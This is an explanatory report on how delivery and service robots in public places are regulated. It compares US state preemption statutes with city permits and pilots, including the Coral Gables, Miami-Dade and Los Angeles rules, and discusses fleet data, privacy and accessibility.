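# Rules for Delivery and Service Robots in Public Places, and Who Sets Them

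## Sidewalk robots, public places and who has power over them

A delivery robot is a small electric machine that carries meals, groceries or parcels along sidewalks and over crosswalks. It drives itself, or a remote operator steers it using its cameras. Most US laws on these robots use the term personal delivery device, or PDD. The City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* compares the most popular models to little coolers on wheels. Two companies alone reported more than 5,000 of them in 2026. Other robots clean floors, patrol lobbies and carry medicines in hospitals, stations and airports. State legislatures, city councils, national governments, standards committees, the companies and building managers all claim a role in setting the rules for these machines, and their claims overlap.

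### One delivery, step by step

Coco Robotics runs robots in several US cities and one place in Europe. Before it opens in a new city, its robots spend about a week driving around to map sidewalks, ramps and obstacles such as poles and construction zones, according to Semafor's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*.

Serve Robotics, a company that split off from Uber in 2021, describes its delivery routine in its annual report for 2025. Each morning its robots leave a depot near the area they serve. When a customer orders on a platform such as Uber Eats or DoorDash, a robot drives to the restaurant, waits outside and notifies the staff, often on the tablet where they already receive orders. An employee puts the food in the cargo bin, which locks. The robot drives to the address, where the customer meets it at the curb and opens the lid with the delivery app or a code on the touch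 screen. Because the robot usually stops a little short of the door, someone has to be able to go out and fetch the bag. At night the robots return to the depot to recharge.

Serve's robots navigate with cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. Their software identifies sidewalk surfaces, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and predicts where the moving ones will go. According to Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, the company's robots have twelve cameras and radar, slow down when something is beside them and stop when something is in front of them.

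Crosswalks are harder because robots mix with cars there. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company's fleet makes more than 125,000 road crossings a day, which is roughly forty per robot. At Serve, remote supervisors follow the fleet by video over the mobile network and can help at an intersection or when a robot gets stuck. Serve designed the robot's braking system to override any supervisor's command that would cause a collision, and a mechanical brake to stop the machine if its power or computer fails, but the robots may not always behave as designed on a crowded street.

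It is hard to tell how closely humans supervise delivery robots. Serve classes its robots as Level 4, the industry's term for machines that can drive without human oversight for periods of time under set conditions, which lets one supervisor look after several deliveries at once. Starship has told pedestrians that a remote assistant constantly monitors its robots, but its April 2026 announcement described them as crossing roads "without active human supervision". The statement to pedestrians is undated and may be older. A law that requires a human monitor achieves little unless it limits how many robots one person may watch. Companies have a reason to raise that number, as Serve counts labor as the largest cost of delivery.

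A typical robot weighs less than an adult and moves at walking pace or somewhat faster. Starship says its robot weighs about 80 pounds without cargo and travels at about 4 miles per hour. Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, the catalogue record of a 2017 model, lists nearly the same speed, a load of up to 9.1 kilograms and deliveries within 6 kilometers of the starting point. Serve's third-generation robot can reach 11 miles per hour, travel 48 miles on a charge and hold four large pizzas. Boston, which has invited companies to apply for a small trial, wants robots on sidewalks to go not much faster than 5 miles per hour and to weigh no more than 150 pounds with cargo. Serve's robot can go more than twice that fast, so compliance with such a limit depends on how the operator (the company legally responsible for running the robots) sets the software.

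### The companies and their fleets

Starship, founded in 2014 by two Skype veterans, is the largest operator that publishes figures. In April 2026 it reported more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries, and ten million deliveries since it began. The previous November it had 2,700 robots at 270 locations, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. About 1,200 of the 3,000 robots served US university campuses, according to Food On Demand's *Starship CEO explains decision to halt U.S. university operations*. In June 2026 Starship announced that it would move those robots to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States.

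Serve Robotics had roughly 2,050 deployed robots in 44 cities across 14 states at the end of March 2026, according to *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026). Deployed robots are not necessarily in use, and Serve Robotics (2026) reported that a daily average of 792 robots, including indoor robots, made deliveries in the second quarter of 2026. A city that wants a fleet cap, a limit on how many robots a company may have in service at once, needs the daily figure more than the number deployed.

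When Coco Robotics (2026) launched its second-generation robot in February, it did not give its fleet size, but it aimed to have thousands of robots by the end of the year. It had made over 500,000 deliveries since its founding in 2020. The new model is no longer only a sidewalk robot, because it can also use bike lanes and roads where the law allows.

Service robots clean, carry, guard, guide or inform, mostly indoors, in places open to people who did not choose to deal with them. Moxi, a hospital robot that Serve acquired when it bought Diligent Robotics in January 2026, rides elevators, opens secured doors with a badge reader and brings medicines and lab samples to nurses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards, uses a wider term, public-area mobile robot, for machines that move among the public indoors or out. Robotaxis, a separate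 category, are full-size road vehicles that drive themselves and carry paying passengers under federal and state rules written for cars.

### People who never agreed to meet a robot

A factory robot works near people whom an employer has hired, trained and told where to stand, and the rules for that setting are mature. The US workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), draws on an ISO standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in its guidance. On a sidewalk, nobody has the employer's role. MassRobotics, a robotics center in Boston, made this point after a September 2025 workshop with people from government, industry, healthcare, urban planning and standards organizations. Passers-by have not opted in, have had no training and may not want to interact with the robot, so the participants said the robot should adapt to them. The organizers mention no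 group of pedestrians or disabled people among the attendees, though they later asked accessibility advocates for comments.

In practice, pedestrians can end up giving way to robots. In *Make Room for Robots*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews quote a Chicago pedestrian who met a delivery robot with its headlights on: "we instinctively got out of its way." Moe and Andrews contrast these encounters with one-to-one uses, such as an exoskeleton that helps a paralyzed patient walk, where the user can consent and a therapist stands by. A company cannot get consent from everyone on a street. Someone with authority over the place has to accept or refuse the risk on their behalf, and much of the dispute over these robots is about who holds that authority.

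### Who can make rules, and about what

According to the MassRobotics workshop, most existing regulations treat robots as products, vehicles or pilot programs. A different body tends to make the rules for each category.

National governments can set safety requirements that a robot must meet before anyone sells or uses it. They also pass laws that apply wherever the robot goes. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act, the federal civil-rights law for disabled people, already applies on public sidewalks, regardless of state or city rules on robots.

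A state or province usually decides whether the law treats the robot as a pedestrian, a vehicle or something of its own. That status determines where the robot may travel and who must yield to whom. Right-of-way is otherwise unclear, because the law assumes that everyone on the street is a human or a machine under human control. Serve, a robot operator, counts over 25 US states with laws that explicitly permit delivery robots. It also holds that robots may use most American sidewalks by default, even where no law mentions them. This reading is convenient for an operator because it leaves anyone who objects to take action.

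Cities manage the public right-of-way, the streets and sidewalks that a public body keeps open for everyone to travel on. Los Angeles, for example, has set speed limits, weight caps and data-sharing requirements for delivery robots, using the same tools that cities use to regulate food carts, sidewalk cafés and rental scooters.

The manager of a building or campus controls the premises. A mall can set its hours and ask a visitor to leave, and a transit authority decides what may stand on a platform. This power helps explain why delivery robots first spread at universities, where one institution could give permission to serve many customers. The public may still object to robots that a manager allows. When New York's police department tried security robots on subway platforms in 2023, riders did not understand what the robots added to security cameras or what would happen to the footage.

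The draft 4448 series from ISO, an international standards body, covers how a sidewalk robot should behave and signal to people around it, and how operators should report incidents. The drafts include a duty to stand aside and a "shy distance" to keep from people. American operators have to follow them only if a law, permit or contract refers to them. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that cities could refer to the standard in permit conditions once it matures, much as OSHA drew on the factory standard.

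When two of these powers overlap, the outcome often depends on preemption, in which a higher government's law removes or limits a lower government's power to make its own rules. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration's authority over US airspace preempts most local control of drone flight, so a city cannot change a drone's route. It can still regulate noise and the zoning of launch sites, and Princeton, Texas, has used such ordinances to set operating hours for drone delivery hubs. Preemption rarely removes all of a city's power, and most disputes are over how much remains.

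A permit lets a company operate under set conditions, and the city can suspend or withdraw it if the company breaks them. A pilot is a permitted trial with an end date, and the program ends then unless the council decides to continue it. A moratorium is a temporary stop while officials study the matter or write rules. Unlike a ban, it is meant to lead to a later decision, although a council that keeps renewing a moratorium gets much the same effect.

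### From nine robots to thousands

The first rules on delivery robots came when there were few robots to regulate. Virginia passed the first US state law in early 2017, and Idaho and Wisconsin followed within months. San Francisco took a different approach that December. According to Associated Press' *Delivery robots will need permits to roam San Francisco* (2017), Supervisor Norman Yee proposed an outright ban but settled for permits, with a citywide maximum of nine robots. The chief executives of Starship, Marble and Postmates (whose robot project later became Serve) wrote to say that they welcomed government regulation.

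Campuses came next. Starship started at George Mason University in Virginia in 2019 and spread to 67 campuses, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), and universities quickly sought replacements when it left. Growth on city sidewalks is much more recent. Serve's fleet grew twentyfold during 2025, to more than 2,000 robots, The Robot Report wrote that December.

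Opposition to delivery robots grew as companies deployed more of them. In February 2026 a Chicago alderman announced a block on further expansion in one of the city's 14 pilot neighborhoods, and by mid-April more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the program. By the summer, cities including Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson had barred delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes. Companies still kept expanding, including in Chicago. In early December 2026, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported that the new service could reach more than 48,000 residents.

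### Five answers and a separate case

People who argue over who should set these rules take five main positions. Some legislators and companies want one state law, so that robots face the same rules in every town. City officials who favor permits and pilots want to admit robots on conditions that they can tighten or withdraw. Opponents want councils to ban or pause the robots because they believe the sidewalk is for people. In Japan, South Korea and parts of Europe, national authorities play a larger role and approve the machine itself. Others want industry, government and technologists to write common standards together, which any of these governments could adopt. Hospitals, stations and airports are a separate case because a manager already decides what to allow in, and the open question is what that manager owes to the people inside.

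## One state law that limits what cities may do

At least 23 US states had a law on delivery robots at the end of 2022, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. Serve's more recent count is above 25. These laws usually allow robots on sidewalks if they meet a short list of conditions. Many also restrict what rules cities may add, which is the disputed part. Iowa's law lets cities add very little, while Florida's is loose enough that two neighboring local governments have read it in opposite ways.

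### The case for a single rule

Delivery areas cross city limits. Robots work in Miami, Miami Beach and Coral Gables, three cities in one county, and someone in Coral Gables may order from a restaurant in Miami. If each council sets its own speed limit, permit form and reporting deadline, the operator may have to follow two sets of rules on one trip. Software can easily change a robot's speed at a border, but the company has to pay staff to handle applications, insurance certificates and council hearings in every new city.

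In *State and Local Governments Should Support Responsible Deployment of Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Sujai Shivakumar argues that statewide rules lower these costs and prevent worse problems. The paper cites San Francisco as a warning. Besides its nine-robot limit, the city required a human operator to be present at all times, which Shivakumar believes made citywide service impractical. A few cities with rules like these in one metropolitan area would leave gaps that a company could not route around.

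A small town council is also unlikely to have an engineer who can judge how far a loaded robot travels before it stops. A state transport department can test that once for every town. Drivers already benefit from uniform rules, since a stop sign means the same thing in every town. Many states also do not let cities write their own rules for self-driving cars.

Supporters add that a robot is slower and far lighter than the car it replaces, so it brings much less energy into a collision. This is true, but the delivery also moves from the road to the sidewalk, so people on the road get the benefit while people on the sidewalk get a new obstacle. If the customer would otherwise have walked to the restaurant, the robot replaces no car and nobody gets this benefit.

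### What the statutes contain

A robot may use sidewalks only if it fits the state's definition of a personal delivery device. A 2020 Arizona State Senate fact sheet summarizes that state's current definition as a machine made to carry cargo in pedestrian areas or along highways, using automated driving technology that a human supports and supervises remotely. The Iowa Legislature's *Chapter 321O* uses nearly the same words and adds a weight limit of 550 pounds before cargo, about seven times the weight of an empty Starship robot.

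Florida's definition caps the speed at 10 miles per hour and leaves the maximum weight to the state transport department. As of February 2026 the department had written no rules on the robots, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), so Florida had no weight limit. This weakens the argument from expertise, because the department was the body best equipped to set a limit and had not done so.

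Arizona's first delivery robot law, from 2018, capped robots at 200 pounds and required insurance and working brakes. According to Fronteras Desk's *Delivery Robots Will Soon Share Arizona Public Sidewalks*, state senators had removed those conditions from the bill but restored them after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The 2020 rewrite dropped the weight limit, leaving weight out of the definition.

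Speed limits vary just as much. Arizona allows 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas, but the Arizona Legislature's *Areas of operation; speed limits* lets a city lower the limit to as little as 7 if it finds 12 unreasonable or unsafe. Iowa's limit is 6, according to Counsel Stack's *Areas of operation* (2026), a page in an online legal database.

| State | Top speed on sidewalks | On roads | Weight limit |
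|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 12 mph | Up to 20 mph, on the side or shoulder | None in the definition |
| Iowa | 6 mph | Up to 20 mph, where the road's own limit is 40 mph or less | 550 lb before cargo |
| Missouri | 10 mph | Allowed, with no separate speed limit | None in the robot statute |
| New Hampshire | 10 mph | Up to 20 mph | 80 lb, according to Supply Chain Dive |
| Florida | 10 mph | Only to cross at a crosswalk | Left to the transport department |

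Under the Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), a robot on a sidewalk has the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* uses almost the same wording.

Missouri law gives robots a pedestrian's responsibilities but does not mention rights. The full text at Counsel Stack bars robots from blocking the public right-of-way and from unreasonably interfering with motor vehicles on roads, but it does not expressly require them to yield to people on foot. Pedestrians therefore have to rely on the general pedestrian rules, which were not really written to settle who steps aside on a sidewalk.

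Arizona and Iowa require robots to yield to all other traffic, including pedestrians. Iowa also does not treat a lawfully operating robot as a vehicle. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Applicable law* (2026), a person injured by a robot brings a claim under the rules for harm caused by pedestrians.

Florida and New Hampshire require an operator to control or monitor the robot, but neither limits how many robots one person may watch. Both states, like Missouri, require $100,000 of liability insurance for an operator's combined fleet, so a company with 500 robots needs no more coverage than a company with five. Missouri also bars operators from selling third parties images that identify people, though operators may use the images to improve their own products. The robot sections of the other four statutes seem to lack this protection.

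State laws on robots differ most in the power they leave to cities. An Arizona city may not regulate robots in a way that is inconsistent with the state article, but the Arizona Legislature's *Local authority regulations; peace officers* lets it prohibit them in a specified zone, or during certain hours in that zone, to protect public health and safety. New Hampshire forbids local bans but permits "reasonable" restrictions after stakeholders have had a chance to comment. Missouri cities may regulate how robots operate for the welfare and safety of residents, but they may not regulate the robots' design, manufacture, maintenance or type of cargo, or tax them more heavily than similar property.

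Of the five states, Iowa limits its cities the most. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Regulation by local authorities* (2026), a city may keep robots off certain roads and pedestrian areas where they would be a safety hazard. It may not otherwise limit their hours, areas or cargo, or add fees, taxes, licenses, registrations or equipment requirements.

Florida allows robots on sidewalks by default, and a city has to justify each limit it sets. The Florida Senate's *Powers of local authorities* (2024) opens sidewalks and crosswalks to robots but preserves each city's and county's power to adopt "regulations for the safe operation" of them. Under the same section, a local government may decide by ordinance whether to permit scooters, golf carts and electric bicycles on sidewalks at all. The 2017 House bill, in the version on file with the Florida Senate, would have added delivery robots to that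 list, but the law that passed did not.

Strict state limits on cities can also hurt the robot companies. Shivakumar notes that Virginia and Wisconsin barred cities from regulating robots further but still let them ban robots. A council that only wants slower robots near a school must then either accept them as they are or ban them.

### One ordinance in three states

Suppose a city passes an ordinance with four parts. Each operator must buy an annual permit for $500. No robot may run anywhere in the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Robots must stay out of school zones at the start and end of the school day. And no company may have more than 30 robots in service.

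In Iowa, only the school-zone ban has much chance of surviving. The statute expressly forbids local licenses, fees and limits on hours, so it bars the permit and the curfew. It does not mention fleet caps, but its list of forbidden rules is expressly incomplete, and a cap is hard to see as anything but an additional restriction. The school-zone ban can stand if the council shows that robots would be a safety hazard in those particular places. General unease about robots near children would probably not be enough.

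The same ban is safe in Arizona, where the law allows this kind of zone with set hours. The curfew is vulnerable as written, because a whole city is hard to defend as a "specified zone". If the council limits it to a crowded nightlife district, it should hold. Whether the fee and the cap are legal depends on what counts as inconsistent with the state article. An operator would argue that the state has granted access, and that a city can't charge for it or ration it. The city could reply that the local-powers clause doesn't ban fees, and that a legislature that wants to ban them can do so explicitly, as Iowa's did. This reply is stronger for the fee than for the cap, because the cap would turn some robots away entirely.

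In Florida, the legality of all four parts depends on whether they regulate safe operation. The school-zone ban clearly does. A permit probably does too, because Miami Beach already requires one. The fee looks lawful for now, partly because legislators tried to outlaw such fees in 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if existing law already banned them. The curfew is harder to defend because it closes every sidewalk to robots for eight hours a day, while state law opens sidewalks to them.

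Local governments disagree about whether they may cap the number of robots. The Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables* reports that Coral Gables cannot dictate how many operate in the city. Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), a proposal that came to the county commission in July, would have let officials limit the number of robots under each permit, provided the limit did not effectively prohibit robots in any zone. Both positions rely on the same sentence of state law, and a court might accept either.

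### What Coral Gables and Miami-Dade tried

Serve began running robots in the Miami area in early 2025. At launch, it operated on Lincoln Road, a pedestrian promenade that restricts cycling in the early morning and bans recreational motorized vehicles, according to Axios' *Miami's newest robot fleet handles UberEats deliveries* (2025). Miami Beach, which contains Lincoln Road, was the first of the local governments to act, adopting rules in early 2026.

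Coral Gables has older, narrower sidewalks. Its police had received no complaints of collisions or injuries when the commission took up the subject, according to Gables Gazette's *Robots on the sidewalk*, but Vice Mayor Rhonda Anderson said that robots straddle the middle of the sidewalk and do not move aside for people with wheelchairs, walkers or strollers.

In June 2026 the commission voted 5–0 to cut the speed limit from 10 to 7 miles per hour and to restrict advertising on the robots. Coral Gables Magazine's *At Its Only Meeting in June, the City Commission* reports that Serve got six months to comply, so the deadline is in December. The restrictions also require robots to yield to pedestrians at all times and bar them from loitering for more than 30 minutes unless they are picking up or delivering food.

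The speed figure was a compromise. Anderson had proposed 6, Serve preferred 8 for efficiency, and Mayor Vince Lago suggested 7. Two commissioners would have preferred to wait until they had heard more from the company. The meeting gives some support to doubts that councils have the expertise for this.

A lower speed also does little about the complaint that started the process. Serve's director of accessibility, Yariel Diaz, explained that the robots keep to the middle to avoid opening car doors and people stepping in from the street, and that if a robot can't move away quickly, it stops and waits for its remote supervisor. A robot that stops has more or less yielded to a person on foot, but Anderson objected that a wheelchair user on a narrow path may have to back up. Florida's robot statute requires robots to yield but doesn't specify how, and a city rule that only repeats the duty leaves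 the same gap. The state duty was in force all along, though, and Florida law lets cities prosecute violations of its traffic chapter when their own police bring the charge, so better enforcement might have done more for Anderson's constituents than the 7-mile-per-hour limit.

Miami-Dade County attempted much broader regulation. Commissioner Micky Steinberg's proposal would have required every operator to get a yearly permit. Robots would have had to come to a full stop before each crosswalk, stay under 5 miles per hour while crossing, and go no faster than 6 in areas the county designated as crowded. The ordinance would have kept them out of school zones while the lower school speed limit was in effect. Operators would have had 24 hours to report any injury or property damage and six hours to remove a broken robot. Fines would have ranged from $250 to $500.

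The drafters tried to stay within state law by limiting most of the county's powers over zones, hours and fleet size to measures that would not "effectively prohibit" robots. They also let each municipality adopt stricter or looser rules, so the countywide ordinance would not have ended the differences between neighboring cities that companies complain about.

Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026) reported that the proposal cleared the county's Transportation Committee in October, and Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026) reported that commissioners expected to take a final vote on November 17. County budget rules, rather than state preemption, then stopped the plan. The program would have cost more than its fees would bring in, which county code bars, and Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery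 robot regulations* (2026) described the plan as buried.

A local government that must fund a permit program from fees cannot run one if the state forbids fees. Florida came close to doing so in 2026. Senate Bill 1220, a long transportation bill, would have banned local operating fees for delivery robots and let the robots use bike lanes and road shoulders at up to 20 miles per hour. The Florida Senate's *Committee Amendment* (2026) would also have stopped cities from restricting advertising on the robots. The Florida House's *House Amendment* (2026) would have allowed local safety rules only if they were consistent with the state chapter, which is roughly Arizona's test. The bill also kept robots out of theme parks, so its sponsors accepted that some places have reason to refuse them.

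The bill died on March 13, 2026, while passing between the two chambers (Florida Senate, 2026). If it had passed with the advertising clause, Coral Gables could not have restricted advertising on the robots three months later.

### Who wrote the bills

Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT) looked into the origin of these laws after FedEx brought a bill to the state's legislature in 2020. FedEx was developing a delivery robot called Roxo and wanted permission to run such machines on state highways. The department raised concerns about crashes, disabled access, enforcement and local oversight, and the bill failed. MnDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2021) reported that nine states had passed laws authorizing robots on roads, sidewalks and shoulders, and that "most of these laws were authored by FedEx and other PDD companies."

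The wording of the statutes supports this account. A second Minnesota bill, from 2021, defined a robot by its "automated driving technology, including software and hardware", operating with a human's remote support and supervision. Arizona's and Iowa's definitions contain the same phrase. The Minnesota bill also had the same speed limits as Arizona's law, 12 miles per hour among pedestrians and 20 on roads, and it barred local governments from having different laws. The matching words make it likely that the legislatures worked from a common template, but they don't prove that a company wrote a particular statute, because legislatures also copy one another.

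Carl Hansen, who ran government relations at Coco, told Supply Chain Dive that differences between state laws often depend on which company led the effort. In 2017 and 2018, Starship worked on bills that suited its robot, which held about 20 pounds. In 2019 and 2020, Amazon and FedEx pushed for laws that suited their robots, and FedEx's Roxo could carry 100 pounds. FedEx has since canceled Roxo, but a law stays in force until a legislature changes it.

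The companies openly acknowledge their part in this, saying that legislators had no experience of these machines and needed someone who did. Starship's chief executive at the time, Alastair Westgarth, said that some bills meant to make the rollout safe would have hindered delivery, so the company has to take part for the rules to work. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, contrasted asking for permission with the rapid arrival of rental scooters, which soured the public on them. The resulting laws do impose duties on the companies, such as equipping robots with identification numbers and brakes. Most of the five states here also expressly require the robots to yield.

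This is a fair defense of industry drafting as a source of technical detail, but a weaker defense of the clauses on local power, because a company knows a lot about braking but has no special knowledge of whether a town should be able to close a school zone to robots. Legislatures can also refuse industry drafts. Governor Laura Kelly of Kansas vetoed a robot bill in 2022 because it left open the minimum liability provisions and who would enforce the rules. After consulting delivery companies, disability officials and local governments, MnDOT recommended that local governments keep the power to regulate robots and that the state avoid a law tailored to one company's technology.

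### Do differing local rules hold the business back?

There is little evidence that operators prefer states that restrain their cities, as they should if local rules did serious damage. Restaurant Business names three cities where robots have become a common sight. Two of them, Los Angeles and Chicago, attach conditions to robots, and the third, Miami, is in a state that leaves local governments a good deal of power over safety. Serve was still expanding in Chicago in December 2026. MnDOT found the same pattern in early 2021, when the industry was tiny. California had the most deployments, ahead of Arizona, Texas, Michigan and Florida. Iowa, which limits its cities most tightly of the five states compared here, is on neither list.

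Serve's national total of about 2,050 robots does not show how many are in states with strict preemption. Even a full count by state would not isolate the effect of the rules, mainly because companies go where the restaurants and customers are. Los Angeles might have twice as many robots if its rules were looser, while Des Moines might have none whatever its rules. The comparison also leaves out companies that looked at the paperwork and never started. San Francisco's early rules suggest that a city can keep delivery robots out if its rules are strict enough.

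Coral Gables may soon offer a better test of the claim about local rules, because Serve runs similar robots under different rules in neighboring cities. At the city's limit of 7 miles per hour, a robot takes about eight and a half minutes to cover a mile, only about one minute longer than at the 8 miles per hour Serve prefers. At the meeting where the city imposed the limit, Serve's lobbyist called Coral Gables a "priority jurisdiction" and objected mainly over advertising. If Serve cuts its service there but maintains it in Miami, the claim will be much stronger.

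A permissive state law doesn't guarantee much business either. Pennsylvania legalized delivery robots in 2020, and the operator Kiwibot ran a pilot in Pittsburgh from September to December 2021. The company completed four deliveries to customers and 972 simulated ones, then decided against a rollout there because cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees kept stopping the robots.

When executives complain about a patchwork of rules, they often mean the differences between states. Ritukar Vijay, who runs the delivery-robot company Ottonomy, told Supply Chain Dive that getting the states to agree would be "a nightmare". Georgia allowed robots of up to 500 pounds at 4 miles per hour, while New Hampshire allowed 80 pounds at 10 miles per hour. State laws that override city rules don't remove these differences, some of which exist because different companies wrote different laws.

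The burden a local rule puts on an operator also depends on what it governs. An operator can adjust to a new speed limit, curfew or closed zone in software, and Miami-Dade's draft would have required robots to have that capability. Equipment is harder to change. The same draft called for reflectors, lights and an alert that pedestrians could hear within 15 feet, and if a neighboring city required a different alert, the company would have to rebuild its robots or keep two fleets. The case for one statewide rule is therefore strong for equipment but weak for speeds, hours and places. Missouri's law comes closest to dividing state and local authority this way, although it sets the top sidewalk speed for the whole state and, unlike New Hampshire's, has no clause that expressly forbids a local ban.

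## City permits and pilot programmes

City permits mostly control how fast, when and where robots may operate. Cities that issue permits argue that whoever looks after the sidewalk should set these limits. A robot that causes no trouble on a wide boulevard can completely block a wheelchair where a tree root has pushed up half the path.

### Why cities want the decision

The director of the Los Angeles bureau that maintains sidewalks, curb ramps and street trees told the city council that bringing them up to standard would take significant investment (Mozee, 2026, *Resources Needed to Meet Industry Standards or Best Practices*). A city with substandard sidewalks has good reason to keep robots off its worst blocks, and its crews know which blocks those are. West Hollywood, which borders Los Angeles, barred robots from substandard sidewalks in 2021, according to WEHOonline (2024). A state could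 set a minimum width for every sidewalk, but it is unlikely to keep a list of bad ones.

People who find a robot blocking a curb ramp tend to call city hall rather than the state transport department. Under a permit, those calls matter to the company because it needs the city's permission to keep operating. A legislature has to pass another law to change a state law, while Los Angeles can change any term of a robot permit at any time. A company that objects can only give up the permit.

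Permits also partly address the complaint that councils lack engineers, since a transport department usually writes the conditions. Coral Gables commissioners settled on 7 miles per hour by splitting the difference in a meeting, whereas the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) can revise its speed limit using collision and injury data.

A city's power to regulate delivery robots has little effect until the city sets rules. In June 2021 a council aide told Pacific Palisades residents that the robots were legal for the time being because of a gap in California law, Shmerling reported in the Palisadian-Post. About 35 robots from two companies were already running in Los Angeles when the council first voted to explore rules, according to the local news site LAist. The same thing happened five years later in neighboring Glendale, where Councilman Dan Brotman said the robots "just appeared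 out of nowhere", LAist's *Delivery bots* reported in spring 2026. Serve says it notified Long Beach before starting there, but such notice is voluntary where a city has no permit system.

### The Los Angeles permit, condition by condition

LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) set the terms on which a company may run robots in the city. Each permit lasts at most a year, and all expire on the same date.

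LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices Version 1.0 Permit Application* asks a company to name the neighborhoods it will serve, supply a digital map of its service area and document its talks with the neighborhood councils, which are local advisory bodies. LADOT can create "Special Operations Zones" with extra rules in areas where robots cause crowding or are parked badly.

Robots may not park on sidewalks, but the rules define parking as a stop of more than an hour. They call a shorter stop "dwelling" and allow it if the robot leaves enough clearance for pedestrians and stays away from corners, crosswalks, curb ramps, bus stops, disabled parking zones and a few other places. Coral Gables limits stops to 30 minutes, except for pickups and deliveries.

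The Los Angeles rules set no curfew for robots, although a 2025 council motion lists "hours of operation" among the subjects they cover. The rules require lights for travel in the dark and forbid leaving robots on the roadway overnight. A resident who objects to robots passing at 2 a.m. would have to persuade LADOT to create a special zone.

The speed limit is 5 miles per hour on sidewalks and crosswalks and 15 on roads and shoulders. Companies must limit their use of the road where there is a sidewalk. Robots may weigh no more than 100 pounds.

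The fleet cap allows each company up to 450 robots before LADOT grants any exceptions. A company may base up to 75 robots in each of three neighborhood council areas, and in each of three more if those areas score 5.5 or less on the city's Equity Index, a condition that steers growth toward poorly served districts. A second company in the same area gets its own 75. The cap applies to where robots are based, so it doesn't limit how many pass a given corner.

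In May 2026, ABC7's *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* reported that Serve had 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighborhoods, up from two neighborhoods in 2023. A resident who reads the 2021 rules would not expect a fleet of that size, but the figures don't prove a breach. LADOT may approve more robots at its discretion, the 40 neighborhoods may include some outside the city limits, and a robot can serve an area where it isn't based.

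Every robot must carry a visible identifier, a toll-free number and an email address for complaints, plus a sign in raised characters and Braille so that a blind person can report it. The operator must also connect to MyLA311, the city's service request system, and move a badly parked or broken robot within two hours of hearing from the city. The weak point is that the operator is responsible for closing tickets about its own robots. A city employee would have to reopen a ticket, or phone the person who complained, to find out whether the problem had been fixed.

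The penalties in Los Angeles are mostly severe. Under the City of Los Angeles ordinance (2023), LADOT can suspend or revoke a permit or cut the fleet. Under the rules, the city can also end a permit at any time, and the company then has ten business days to remove its robots. In an emergency, LADOT can order every robot out of an area. A company that loses its permit for false data can't reapply for at least a year. The rules set no fine for a single robot that blocks a ramp, so the city can do little about small, frequent faults except threaten to cut the fleet.

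These rules have been under revision since September 2025. In a motion, Los Angeles councilmember Hernandez (2025) noted that the city had never reassessed the pilot's outcomes and asked LADOT to evaluate deployment, permit fees and the division of enforcement duties. The council's transportation committee took up the motion that October (Los Angeles City Council, 2025), and in spring 2026 Hernandez expected LADOT's report later that year.

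### What data the city receives

Los Angeles gets information about robots in two forms. One is a live feed in the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a shared format, published by the Open Mobility Foundation, for exchanging data between cities and vehicle companies. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) already required scooter companies to use MDS. A robot operator must register each machine through MDS before putting it on the street and keep the required information available to LADOT around the clock.

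LADOT also publishes its parking boundaries and special zones to companies through MDS, so their software can pick up a new boundary directly. The 2021 rules required MDS version 1.1 or later and referred to a version for delivery robots that LADOT had not yet published.

The other form is reporting. Operators must tell the city:

- for whom they deliver, and how many deliveries each robot completes
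- the time, distance and route of each delivery, with a map of the most used routes
- collisions with "any form of traffic or property"
- theft, vandalism and hacking

These reports show quite well where robots go, but they are poor evidence of how robots affect pedestrians, because the list doesn't expressly cover a robot that traps someone on a narrow path without touching them. The rules also set no deadline for reporting a collision.

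The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) requires companies to disclose each month the data they collect in testing, including location data and photographs. Companies must also report malfunctions, collisions with people or street furniture, and public complaints, including those the city would not otherwise receive.

Detailed route data can expose where customers live, so LADOT classes data on individual robots as confidential and withholds it from public-records requests. Police and other agencies need a court order, subpoena or similar legal process to see it. As a result, a disability group can't use the records to check a company's account of what happened on a particular block. LADOT could publish totals by street without revealing anyone's address.

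These safeguards cover the data a company sends to the city, not the video it keeps, and the Los Angeles rules put no limit on filming passers-by. In October 2026, CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reported on two class actions alleging that the companies illegally collect biometric information (data about people's bodies that can identify them). Boston asks companies in its terms to be careful not to collect information that identifies residents. The city clerk of Culver City, a separate city on the west side of Los Angeles, said that the operators' agreement would restrict data collection and sharing.

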